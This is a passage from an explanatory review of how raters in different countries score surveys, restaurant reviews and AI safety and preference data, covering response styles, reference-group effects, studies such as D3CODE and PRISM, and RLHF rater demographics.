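| Five-point rating | 13.3 | 7.2 | 46% | 72% |
| Seven-point rating | 10.1 | 6.9 | 32% | 69% |
| Ranking | 60.6 | 42.1 | 31% | 25% |

The ranking row uses a different statistic, so its first two figures can't be compared with those above. Harzing and colleagues conclude that ranking is least subject to the language effect and call its reduction "very small". The last column supports this conclusion, but ranking's overall reduction of 31% is almost the same as that for seven-point ratings.

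People may answer rating scales differently in English than in their native language for two reasons. They may shift toward the norms they associate with English, or they may choose safe, neutral answers because they are less sure of themselves in a foreign language. Harzing's 26-country study supports the second explanation, since people with better English gave more extreme answers and fewer middle ones. But people don't always answer more neutrally in English. *Answering tendencies on questionnaires* (2024), a study of Malaysian respondents, cites earlier work in which people who spoke both English and Kannada, an Indian language, answered more extremely in English. A developer who collects all ratings in English may still underestimate how much countries differ.

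Using native languages creates its own problem, because the labels on a scale may not translate exactly. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people assigned numbers to these labels. English speakers put "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while Japanese speakers put the equivalent words at 91 and 101. A Japanese rater who chooses the equivalent of "good" may therefore be giving more praise than an English speaker who chooses "very good".

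### Comparing oneself with the people nearby

Response styles can make countries appear to differ when they don't. People also often judge themselves by comparison with those around them, so the same answer can refer to a different standard in each country. This *reference-group effect* can hide real differences between countries.

Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, use height to show why self-ratings can mislead when compared across countries. Suppose men average 173 cm in one country and 183 cm in another. A man of 175 cm in the first country will probably call himself fairly tall, and a man of 180 cm in the second will probably call himself fairly short. Their self-ratings reverse the true order even though both men answer honestly and use the scale in the same way.

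The researchers suspected that this had happened in research on individualism and collectivism. Psychologists widely believed that North Americans see themselves as more independent and East Asians as more bound to their groups. But in a review of 76 questionnaire comparisons, only 42 pointed in the expected direction and 34 pointed the other way, which is no better than chance.

Heine and colleagues then asked 14 university specialists on Japan, none of them psychologists, which culture each of 23 questionnaire items described better. The specialists had lived in Japan for an average of 23.6 years. For every item, the majority gave the expected answer. The researchers kept the 16 items with the strongest agreement for an experiment with people who knew both cultures. The participants were 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed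 the questionnaire three times, with a different comparison each time.

| Instruction | Result | Effect size (eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison group | Weak difference in the expected direction, not statistically significant | 0.03 |
| Compare yourself with people from the other culture | Strong difference in the expected direction | 0.31 |
| Compare yourself with people from your own culture | Difference in the opposite direction | 0.08 |

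Eta squared runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of variation that an effect explains. The reversal in the last row makes sense for these participants, because Canadians who have lived in Japan may well feel less independent than other Canadians, and Japanese students who went abroad may feel more independent than their friends at home.

Participants might only have been repeating stereotypes about the other country, so Heine and colleagues also analyzed earlier questionnaires that named no comparison group. They reasoned that people who live in the same country share a standard of comparison. Within Canada, people of European descent were more independent and less group-oriented than people of Asian descent. Within Japan, the same was true of students who had spent time in a Western country compared with those who had not. Both effects were small, with an eta squared of 0.04. There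 was no overall difference between the two countries in a sample of about 1,700 people, although one would expect a larger gap between countries than within them.

Acquiescence alone can't explain this. Canadians scored higher than Japanese respondents on both independence and attachment to the group, possibly because they agreed more with everything. But that habit would raise both scores equally, so it wouldn't explain why the gap between them did not differ between the countries. Selection could explain some of the difference within Japan, because independent people may be more likely to travel.

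Heine and colleagues cite critics who drew the opposite conclusion from the same weak questionnaire results. Matsumoto, and Takano and Osaka, argued that the questionnaires were right and the belief in Japanese collectivism was an outdated stereotype. Specialists can share a stereotype too, so the disagreement depends on whether their judgment is a fair test of the questionnaires. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* instead uses behavioral and demographic predictors of conscientiousness as the test. These correlated strongly with people's perceptions of national character, but not with national averages of how people rated themselves or their peers.

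The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* offers a more recent challenge, using three large international datasets. People in richer countries rated their social status higher, and the correlation between average self-ratings and national wealth was strong. If people judged their status only against their neighbors, the two should be unrelated. The preprint concludes that most people read the labels on a scale in the same absolute way.

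This evidence counts against a strong version of the effect, but Heine and colleagues had said that comparison with others is only one influence on self-ratings. A partial effect would reduce the differences between rich and poor countries without removing them. People may also find it easier to compare themselves with the rest of the world on income than on independence or politeness, so the effect probably varies by question.

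Product ratings can have the same problem, because people judge a product against what they are used to. If AI assistants generally work worse in one language, its speakers may rate a mediocre answer highly because it is better than they expected. Neither a longer scale nor a correction for acquiescence would reveal this.

### Online reviews and the opinions of others

Online reviews record how people rate things they chose and paid for, which makes them closer to product feedback than surveys are. But average ratings from two countries are hard to compare because the reviewers may have bought different things, expected different service or used different platforms. Few customers write reviews, and those who do are not typical.

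Chaves (2023), in *Culture and Social Influence*, avoids much of this problem with a study of restaurant reviews on Tripadvisor. He wanted to know how much a restaurant's displayed average rating influences the next reviewer. He couldn't learn this from a simple correlation, because good restaurants have high averages and also receive high ratings from new customers. Instead, he used Tripadvisor's practice of rounding displayed averages to the nearest half star. A restaurant with a true average of 4.24 shows 4.0 stars and one with 4.25 shows 4.5, so reviewers see different scores for restaurants of practically equal quality.

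The analysis had four steps:

1. Chaves collected the complete review histories of a random 6% of restaurants in one city in each of 105 countries. From these he kept 369,457 reviews from 2015 to 2019 by people in 97 countries.
2. For each review, he reconstructed the restaurant's true average just before it and the rounded score that the reviewer would have seen.
3. He kept the 142,206 reviews for which the true average was within 0.1 stars of a rounding threshold. More than half were near 4.25.
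4. He measured how much ratings jumped at the threshold and whether the jump depended on the individualism of the reviewer's country. For this he used the scores of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Around the 4.25 threshold, comparing reviews of the same restaurant, Chaves estimated:

$$\text{jump in rating} = 0.105 - 0.105 \times \text{individualism}$$

The formula gives these predictions for five countries:

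| Reviewer's country | Individualism | Predicted jump in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Brazil | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Japan | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| France | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| United States | 0.91 | 0.01 |

When the rating they see is half a star higher, reviewers in the least individualistic countries raise their own ratings by about a tenth of a star. In a related model, seeing 4.5 rather than 4.0 stars raised their probability of giving five stars from 40% to 43%. For reviewers from the most individualistic countries, this probability fell from 46% to 44%.

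The main threat to this result is that a higher displayed score might attract different customers. Chaves found no jump at the thresholds in reviewers' individualism, their experience on the site, the share who were tourists, or the restaurants' age or prices. Ratings also did not jump at thresholds he made up, such as 4.1 and 4.6, where the displayed score doesn't change. Any remaining selection would probably make conformity look weaker, because a high score attracts people with less of a personal taste for the restaurant, who should rate it lower.

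The result applies mainly to people who review often. Chaves included only those with more than 20 reviews, who wrote about 64% of the reviews he could have used. When he added occasional reviewers, the effect shrank toward zero. Over 60% of occasional reviewers' ratings were five stars, compared with about 41% for frequent reviewers. Many occasional reviewers may write only when they love a restaurant. If so, culture could affect whether they write a review at all, which their ratings would not show.

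Individualism also predicts conformity only roughly for any particular country, since it explained 17% of the variation across 79 countries. Hungary, the Netherlands and Canada all score 0.80 on individualism, but their reviewers conformed to different degrees. Still, individualism predicted conformity better than national income, the share of Protestants or Hofstede's other original cultural dimensions did. Chaves found a similar pattern within Italy, where reviewers conformed more in regions whose people put more emphasis on conformity and obedience in the European Social Survey.

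Hofstede's scores come from surveys of IBM employees, and Heine and colleagues criticize how he built them. For example, wanting good physical working conditions lowers the individualism score, for no clear reason. Chaves partly answers this by showing that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's separate measures of autonomy also predict less conformity. Schwartz's measures are self-reports too, but Chaves measures conformity through behavior, so a shared response style can't easily produce the correlation.

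In *Bringing culture into the picture*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2023) found that Booking.com hotel reviewers from individualistic cultures were more likely than those from collectivist cultures to follow recent ratings. This need not contradict Chaves, who looked at the influence of the overall average, while Kim and colleagues studied what happens when recent ratings differ from it. People in both kinds of culture may follow others but pay attention to different information.

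Kim and colleagues also manipulated participants' style of thinking in an experiment and concluded that thinking style explains the cultural difference. Psychologists distinguish holistic thinking, which takes in the whole context, from analytic thinking, which focuses on particular objects. A holistic thinker might give more weight to the full record, and an analytic thinker to the latest reviews. The experiment provides evidence about the cause that the review data can't, though a brief change in thinking style is not the same as growing up in a culture.

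Both studies concern ratings that people give after seeing other people's ratings. The findings are therefore less relevant to raters who judge AI answers alone, with no average to follow, than to products that show users how popular an answer or assistant is. In those products, ratings from less individualistic countries would contain less independent information.

### Where surveys and reviews agree

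Chaves cites a review of laboratory experiments in which people from individualistic cultures were less likely to conform when a majority made an obvious mistake. Questionnaires on values and his Tripadvisor results show the same ordering of countries.

The evidence on generosity is less consistent. In Harzing's surveys, people in collectivist countries tended to agree more with statements, but on Tripadvisor, reviewers from individualistic countries gave the same restaurants higher ratings. The predicted difference between the two ends of the individualism scale was 0.13 stars when the restaurant's page showed a rating of 4.0 and 0.03 when it showed 4.5. The United States may partly explain the conflict, because it is highly individualistic but its survey respondents also agree at a high rate. The results may also conflict because agreeing with survey statements and rating restaurants highly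 are separate habits.

These differences are small compared with other influences on reviews. Tourists gave about 0.12 stars more than locals at the same restaurants, so reviewers from a country who mostly post on vacation could look generous for that reason alone. Chaves could adjust for this because he knew where reviewers lived, but a simple comparison of national averages would not account for it.

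Surveys and reviews both suggest that ratings from Japan need careful interpretation. Wan and Nakayama compared star ratings with the sentiment of the text in restaurant reviews from Japan, China and the United States. Among Japanese reviewers, positive sentiment did not relate consistently to four- and five-star ratings. This fits Harzing's finding that Japanese respondents agree least and choose midpoints most, but it doesn't prove that Japanese reviewers have the same opinions as others and express them differently, because reviewing customs could affect the text as well as the stars.

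Reviews also support Reynolds and colleagues' finding that cultural differences depend on the setting. *From Big Data to Cultural Intelligence* (2025) analyzed 284,746 negative hotel reviews and argues that cultural values appear differently in complaints about luxury and budget hotels. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction for a country taken from an old survey, or even from another product, will work for ratings of AI answers.

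## Experiments in which people from many countries rate the same texts

A main problem with online reviews is that people in different countries review different things. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same texts. If people in Egypt and Australia judge the same comments, a difference in their average ratings can't be due to one group receiving worse comments.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used different prompts in each country to capture local taboos. Teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts about local hazards, and local raters judged AI answers to them. One prompt pairs a picture of a clock with a question about whether to give it as a gift. This is taboo in Chinese-speaking settings because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. A shared set of texts would probably miss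 such cases. But if raters in Singapore found more answers inappropriate than raters in India did, the difference could be due entirely to the prompts.

Comparisons also fail when the raters change along with the texts. Korean raters agreed closely about answers to English prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about answers to Korean prompts (about 0.5). A company recruited the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the project's own research partners rated the answers to the Korean ones, so the difference in agreement may not be due to language.

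Even when groups rate the same texts, a group's average depends on how harmful its members find the texts, how they use the scale and how they understand the question. But researchers can also compare the pattern of ratings across texts. A habit of giving high numbers raises the ratings of every text, while a dislike of jokes about religion raises only the ratings of texts that contain such jokes.

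### Offensive comments in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English-language social media comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each. Each participant rated 35 comments, plus five control comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

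The researchers deliberately chose comments likely to divide people. Half had divided raters on toxicity in an earlier project, 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% used moral language. The regions would therefore probably disagree less about ordinary text.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analyzed these ratings on a scale where 0 meant "not offensive at all". Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The regional differences remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender or socioeconomic status.

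These differences are small compared with those between individuals. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations of the ratings. Differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region.

Part of the ranking fits the response styles found in surveys, where Latin Americans tend to agree readily with statements and Western Europeans do not. The Chinese average does not fit. It was below 0.6, the lowest of any country. Survey respondents in China often choose the midpoint, but doing so here would have raised their average, because the average rating was well below the midpoint. Davani and colleagues suggest that local norms about language or an unusual sample may be the cause. About two-thirds of the Chinese raters were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country.

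The experiment also tested whether people understood the criterion differently. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, roughly profanity or very rude language meant to insult a person or group, while the other half relied on their own understanding. The F-statistic for region was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, about a fifth lower. Differences between regions remained significant, so a shared definition did not remove most of the disagreement. Davani and colleagues do not report whether chance could explain a drop of this size. The definition described only the top of the scale, so raters had to decide for themselves what the lower ratings meant. People may also disagree about what counts as rude or vulgar.

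### Moral values and shared views

After rating the comments, participants said how well 36 statements described their moral values. Their answers gave each person a score from 1 to 5 on care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) partly explained the differences between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Country averages on these two values did not significantly predict ratings.

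Each person rated both the moral statements and the texts' offensiveness on a five-point scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers could link the two measures even if moral values had no effect. Some of the data fit this explanation. When Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six groups by their moral scores, one group, mostly from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African regions, agreed strongly with statements about all six values. Another group, mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere, agreed least with most of the values. But a general habit should have linked offensiveness to all six values, and only care and purity helped to explain the regional differences, which suggests that moral values do play some part.

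Regional averages also don't show whether people in a region share a view. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this with a *group association index*:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{agreement among members of the group}}{\text{agreement between members and outsiders}}$$

An index of 1 means people agree with members of their own group no more than with outsiders. In the D3CODE data, with ratings reduced to "offensive" or "not offensive", the index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, but 1.00 for the Sinosphere. A researcher who treats the Sinosphere as one culture is therefore averaging ratings from people who have little in common on this task. Agreement was low in every region (alpha between 0.09 and 0.14), partly because the comments were chosen to be divisive.

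A high index can also come from a shared tendency to give one answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues also studied DICES-350, in which 104 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. White men had an index of 1.26, which the researchers attribute to their choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The index would be the same whether these men were less worried by the conversations or needed to be more worried than others before answering "unsafe".

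### Confusion, English and quality checks

D3CODE participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. The share who did so varied by region:

| Region | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| North America, Western Europe, Oceania | 6% |
| Indian Cultural Sphere (India and Singapore) | 4% |
| Arab countries, Latin America | 3% |
| Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa | 2% |

This answer doesn't seem to measure only comprehension. People in North America and Oceania reported confusion about three times as often as people in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa, even though the comments were in English.

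A plausible explanation is that some participants were less willing to admit confusion. Participants had to report a high level of English, and those who had learned it as a second language may have been reluctant to contradict that claim. Native speakers may also have had a stricter standard for what counts as understanding. Someone in Canada may notice that they missed a political reference, while someone in Vietnam may feel that following the words is enough.

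Women chose the option more often than men (5% and 3%), which also suggests that it measures more than comprehension. But the mix of men and women explains little of the regional gap. Women made up 59% of raters in North America and 41% in sub-Saharan Africa, so a two-point gender gap would produce a regional gap of less than half a point. Researchers could separate comprehension from willingness to admit confusion by asking raters to restate some comments in their own words.

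Davani and colleagues removed these reports of confusion before comparing ratings, which left in the guesses of people who were confused but didn't say so. This probably has little effect on the averages. If 4% of a region's ratings were guesses that were one point too high, the region's average would rise by only 0.04 points. The problem is greater for a developer who uses such a button to find confusing answers, because groups that hide their confusion would seem to have the fewest problems.

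Using English also affects which differences the experiment can find. People in Egypt or Vietnam who read English well are probably more familiar with English-speaking cultures than their neighbors are, and people also tend to differ less across countries when they answer in English. Both effects would make cultural differences look smaller. But second-language readers may miss slang or irony, which would create differences unrelated to their values. Davani and colleagues chose English because developers usually collect such ratings in English. The results are therefore more informative about the raters developers hire than about national populations.

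Quality checks may have removed some differences in scale use. The researchers considered the five control comments harmless and excluded anyone who rated even one of them above "not offensive at all". One of these comments told the reader not to be so hard on themselves because life will go on, and a rater who found this condescending would have failed the check. The researchers also excluded people who were unusually fast or slow and those who gave similar answers throughout. These rules remove careless raters, but also people who read English slowly or avoid the ends of a scale.

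If these exclusions were more common in some countries than in others, the remaining samples may be more alike than the populations they came from. Everyone who remained had rated all the harmless control comments 0, so a habit of adding a point to every rating is a less likely explanation for the Arab countries' higher average. The average could still be higher because ratings there rise faster as comments get worse, which corresponds to a higher loading in the measurement model.

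### Separating scale use from sensitivity to severity

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of how ratings respond to severity. Both need a reference label of safe or unsafe for each item, which can come from trained experts who follow written guidelines or from the other raters.

*Monotonic precision area* (MPA) measures whether a higher score reliably means that an item is more likely to be unsafe. Let $p(s)$ be the share of items with score $s$ that the reference labels unsafe. On a scale from 0 to $K$:

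$$\text{MPA}=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(p(s)-\max_{j\le i}p(j)\right)$$

The sum grows when $p(s)$ rises from one score to the next and shrinks when it falls. The researchers divide the sum by $c$, its largest possible value, so that the maximum is 1, and they count negative results as 0.

*Weighted recall area* (WRA) measures how well a rater's scores separate safe items from unsafe ones:

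$$\text{WRA}=\sum_{s=1}^{K}P(\text{score}<s\mid\text{safe})\times P(\text{score}=s\mid\text{unsafe})$$

This equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures.

Suppose three raters score ten safe and ten unsafe images on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Rater | Safe images scored 0, 1 and 2 | Unsafe images scored 0, 1 and 2 | MPA | WRA |
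|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uses the whole scale | 8, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| B mostly chooses the middle | 2, 8, 0 | 0, 8, 2 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| C uses the top score erratically | 8, 0, 2 | 0, 8, 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Rater B's scores are in the right order, since none of the images B scored 0 are unsafe, half of those scored 1 are, and all of those scored 2 are. But B gives most images a 1, so most pairs of one safe and one unsafe image get the same score. Rater C separates safe from unsafe images fairly well, but an image that C scores 2 is less likely to be unsafe than one that C scores 1.

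Simulations by Mishra and colleagues showed a similar contrast. When simulated raters shifted some of their scores downward, WRA fell sharply but MPA hardly changed. The reverse happened when they gave severe items random scores above 0 and everything else a 0. A group with high MPA and low WRA may therefore have a view of severity close to the reference but use the scale differently.

The researchers applied the measures to two datasets but did not compare countries in either. In the first, DIVE, people living in the United States and Britain rated AI-generated images from 0 to 4, and the researchers compared groups by ethnicity, age and gender. The second contains toxicity ratings of 107,620 online comments, with raters grouped by age, sexuality and how important religion is to them.

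With experts as the reference for DIVE, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, while their WRA was similar to that of other groups. They separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did, but their higher scores were a less reliable guide to what the experts considered unsafe. Results for two kinds of image help to show why:

| Group | MPA, sexual images | MPA, violent images |
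|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Latinx raters had the lowest MPA for sexual images but the second-highest for violent ones, and they were among the groups most responsive to the severity of images showing bias. A general habit of using the scale explains this pattern poorly, because it should affect every kind of image. Latinx raters may instead have ranked the severity of sexual images differently from the experts. East Asian raters had fairly low MPA for both sexual and violent images, so a general habit could explain their results.

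The results also depend on the reference. When it came from the other raters, groups of Black raters had the lowest MPA and WRA. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may not capture harms as historically marginalized groups perceive them. A low score can therefore mean that a group disagrees with the majority, even if its members use the scale carefully. With other raters as the reference in the toxicity data, MPA was also lower among LGBTQ+ raters and among those who considered religion important.

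*Rating the Raters* estimates each rater's severity with Rasch models, which place all raters on a common scale. Mishra and colleagues avoid assuming a common scale because it can make a group's distinct view look like error. They acknowledge that no measure of this kind explains why groups differ, and they recommend qualitative research as well.

### Cultural zones in eight datasets

The eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found make it possible to check whether cultural differences appear beyond a single experiment. The researchers fitted *multilevel models*, which separate the effects of raters and items. For ratings on a scale, the model with cultural zones is:

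$$\text{rating}_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{zone}(i)}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $\beta_{\text{zone}(i)}$ is the effect of rater $i$'s cultural zone, $u_i$ is how much higher or lower this rater scores than others from the same zone, $v_j$ is how harmful item $j$ seems to raters in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error. The researchers compared this model with one that left out the zone. In a second analysis, they looked for items that only raters from one part of the Inglehart-Welzel map consider unsafe.

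| Dataset | What people rated | Did people from different countries rate the same items? | Reduction in variance between raters | Items that only one quadrant finds unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | Yes, but not in balanced numbers | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | No | 18.4% | Not tested |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | No | 1.4% | Not tested |
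| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | Yes | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | Yes, but not in balanced numbers | 1.7% | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| D3CODE | Online comments | Yes | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Online posts | Yes | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| Severity | Descriptions of harmful content | Yes | 3.3% | 3.0% |

Adding the zone significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets, all except NLPositionality and CREHate. When the model already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, adding the zone significantly improved it in all except NLPositionality and DIVE. Five datasets showed a significant improvement in both cases.

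Accounting for raters' zone reduced the variance between raters by about 5% on average, but much of that average comes from CulturalFrames. In that dataset each culture rated its own images, so the zone's effect may partly come from differences between the images. In the four datasets where balanced groups of raters from different countries rated the same items, the average reduction was about 4%.

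The model also can't separate greater sensitivity to harm from a habit of giving higher numbers, because it adds the same amount to every rating from people in a zone, as a group's intercept does.

Few items had enough raters from each zone of the map, so Saakyan and colleagues analyzed individual items by the map's four quadrants instead. They estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. They classed an item as *culturally sensitive* if there was a more than 50% chance that one quadrant would find it unsafe and the other three would find it safe. In most datasets, roughly 10% of the items tested were culturally sensitive. A developer without raters from the quadrant that finds such an item unsafe would label it safe.

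The 5% and 10% figures are compatible, because a small difference in opinion can change a majority verdict. Suppose 53% of people in one quadrant and 48% in each of the others would call a comment unsafe. Knowing someone's quadrant would barely help to predict their answer, but the majority verdict would be "unsafe" in the first quadrant and "safe" in the others. The 5% figure is therefore a reason not to use culture to predict what an individual will find harmful. Leaving a group out of the rater pool is still risky, given the 10% figure, because it can change the labels used to train a model.

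The 10% figure is uncertain, partly because of chance. Saakyan and colleagues required only three raters per quadrant. If two quadrants had three raters each and opinion in both was evenly split over an item, the method would class the item as culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Most items had more raters, but chance probably still contributes where opinion is nearly evenly split. When the researchers raised the required probability from 50% to 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%. The rate for severity was also 3%, and chance had much less effect there because each item averaged 742 raters.

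Differences in scale use may also affect the figure. In most of the datasets with a rating scale, Saakyan and colleagues counted any rating above the lowest as unsafe, to miss as few harms as possible. A rating of 1 out of 4 for a slightly coarse comment then counts the same as a 4. A group that reserves 0 for completely innocent texts would appear to find many more items unsafe, even if its members would not want an assistant to avoid those items.

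### Looking for reversals

In the example of the blunt and gentle answers, stricter scoring lowered both ratings but kept their order. So if two groups rank the same two comments in opposite orders, a general response style can't be the reason.

The culturally sensitive items in D3CODE provide some evidence of such reversals. Of the 485 items, 289 seemed unsafe only to raters in the quadrant with traditional values and an emphasis on survival, and 126 only to raters in the quadrant with secular values and an emphasis on self-expression. If raters in the first quadrant were merely readier to give ratings above 0, that could explain the 289, but they would have called the 126 unsafe too. Either raters in the two quadrants object to different content, or chance produced many of these cases.

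Individual examples are weaker evidence. One comment criticized the Roman Catholic Church as slow to change. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. This fits the difference in their values, though a few such splits would be likely by chance among thousands of comments. In an example from Davani and colleagues, majorities in Oceania and three other regions found a comment offensive, while majorities in the Arab countries and three other regions did not. Oceania had one of the lowest average ratings and the Arab countries had the highest, so this example reverses the usual order. But if every region were evenly divided over a comment, the eight regional majorities would split four against four 27% of the time.

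Even if more raters confirmed a reversal, that would not prove that the groups have different standards of harm. The comment in the last example mocked supporters of Donald Trump, and people who follow American politics may have understood it differently from those who don't. Researchers would also have to check what raters thought the comment meant.

D3CODE asked only one question about each comment, which makes it harder to tell why groups rated comments differently. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a test for differential item functioning that needs only the answers to a single question and each person's group. But the test can't distinguish a group whose opinions vary more from one whose ratings respond more strongly to the same differences in opinion, and its author recommends using several questions where possible.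 Researchers running an experiment like D3CODE could also ask whether a website should remove each comment. If two groups rated a comment differently but agreed on whether to remove it, the gap in ratings would be weaker evidence that they wanted different rules.

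## What preference datasets show about raters from different countries

In the experiments above, raters judged how offensive or unsafe a text was. Raters for preference datasets judge how much they like AI answers, or choose the one they like best from several. These judgments are closer to the data used to train assistants. Developers keep most such data private and say little about who produced it, so the best evidence comes from a few open datasets.

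### Who the raters have been

Early RLHF relied on small groups of raters. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, its 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' documents. About half of them were Southeast Asian and 17% were American. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. That year, Anthropic hired raters only in the United States. 68% of these raters were White, and over 70% had a degree.

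OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that they screened applicants for rating work partly by how often the applicants' judgments matched their own, with a flexible minimum of 75%. This kind of screening removes both people who want something different and people who understand the criterion differently. If the remaining raters agree across countries, that may only be because OpenAI chose them for agreeing with its researchers.

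Anthropic did not filter its raters by agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This keeps more of the real variety in people's preferences, but it also keeps differences in how raters interpreted those words, and the two look the same in the data.

Developers have disclosed less since then. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 2023 but did not say how many people made them or where those people lived. *Decoding Alignment* found no description of the raters in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 or GPT-5. In its 2025 document for Claude 4, Anthropic says little more than that it uses outside platforms to hire and manage data workers. Lambert also writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and journalists have traced much of this work to poorer countries.

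*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, including where their data workers live and how they are paid. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies. Without knowing where raters live, outsiders can't check whether an uneven mix of raters from stricter and more lenient countries has distorted a comparison between models.

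Human raters may also influence AI assistants less directly than they used to. Meta reported that AI models generated most of the data for Llama 3's post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. If those models had learned from human ratings, the raters' habits could still affect the final assistant but would be even harder to trace.

Academic papers describe their raters more fully, but often leave out what a cultural comparison needs. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90% of the tasks, but reported language proficiency for only 24% and training for 19%. If raters in one country score answers unusually, readers often can't tell whether those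 raters had trouble with the language. The rates across all such papers may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation prominently.

### PRISM and its unnumbered slider

PRISM is the open dataset with the widest range of nationalities. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its 21 AI models are long out of date, but it is still useful for studying how people rate. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. All spoke English and found the study through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. The researchers matched the American and British samples to census data and ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

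Participants wrote their own prompts. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Participants got no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

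Even with the number hidden, people can differ on what "Perfect" means. One person may drag the slider to the end for any answer without mistakes, while another may never do so. Kirk and colleagues warn that these scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, so a difference between two countries' average PRISM scores is weak evidence that people in one country like the answers more. They still preferred scores because a score shows how strongly someone feels, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse.

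The researchers' own comparison of regions used each person's ranking of the models. They counted how often each model beat each other model and combined the results into a ranking. To limit the effect of subject matter, they used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher in Africa.

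A general habit of scoring harshly can't explain these changes in order, but there are explanations other than regional taste:

- Chance has a large effect in small groups. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the samples often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.
- People in different regions asked about different things. Participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did, for example. The subject affects the ranking, since one model did very well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, and another did the reverse.
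- The researchers treated close scores as ties, with a threshold of five points. Someone who keeps all their scores within a narrow band will have more ties, so their preferences may count for less.

The regional rankings therefore show that a developer who recruits different people may pick a different model, but not that Africans like the Mistral model's way of answering. Kirk and colleagues also identified groups of participants who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. Individuals still preferred different answers, so the choice of subject does not explain all the disagreement.

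#### What a regression on style explains

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether surface features predict scores. Answers scored higher if they were longer, contained a numbered list, or ended with a question such as an offer to say more. Line breaks lowered scores, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though refusals lowered them more. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

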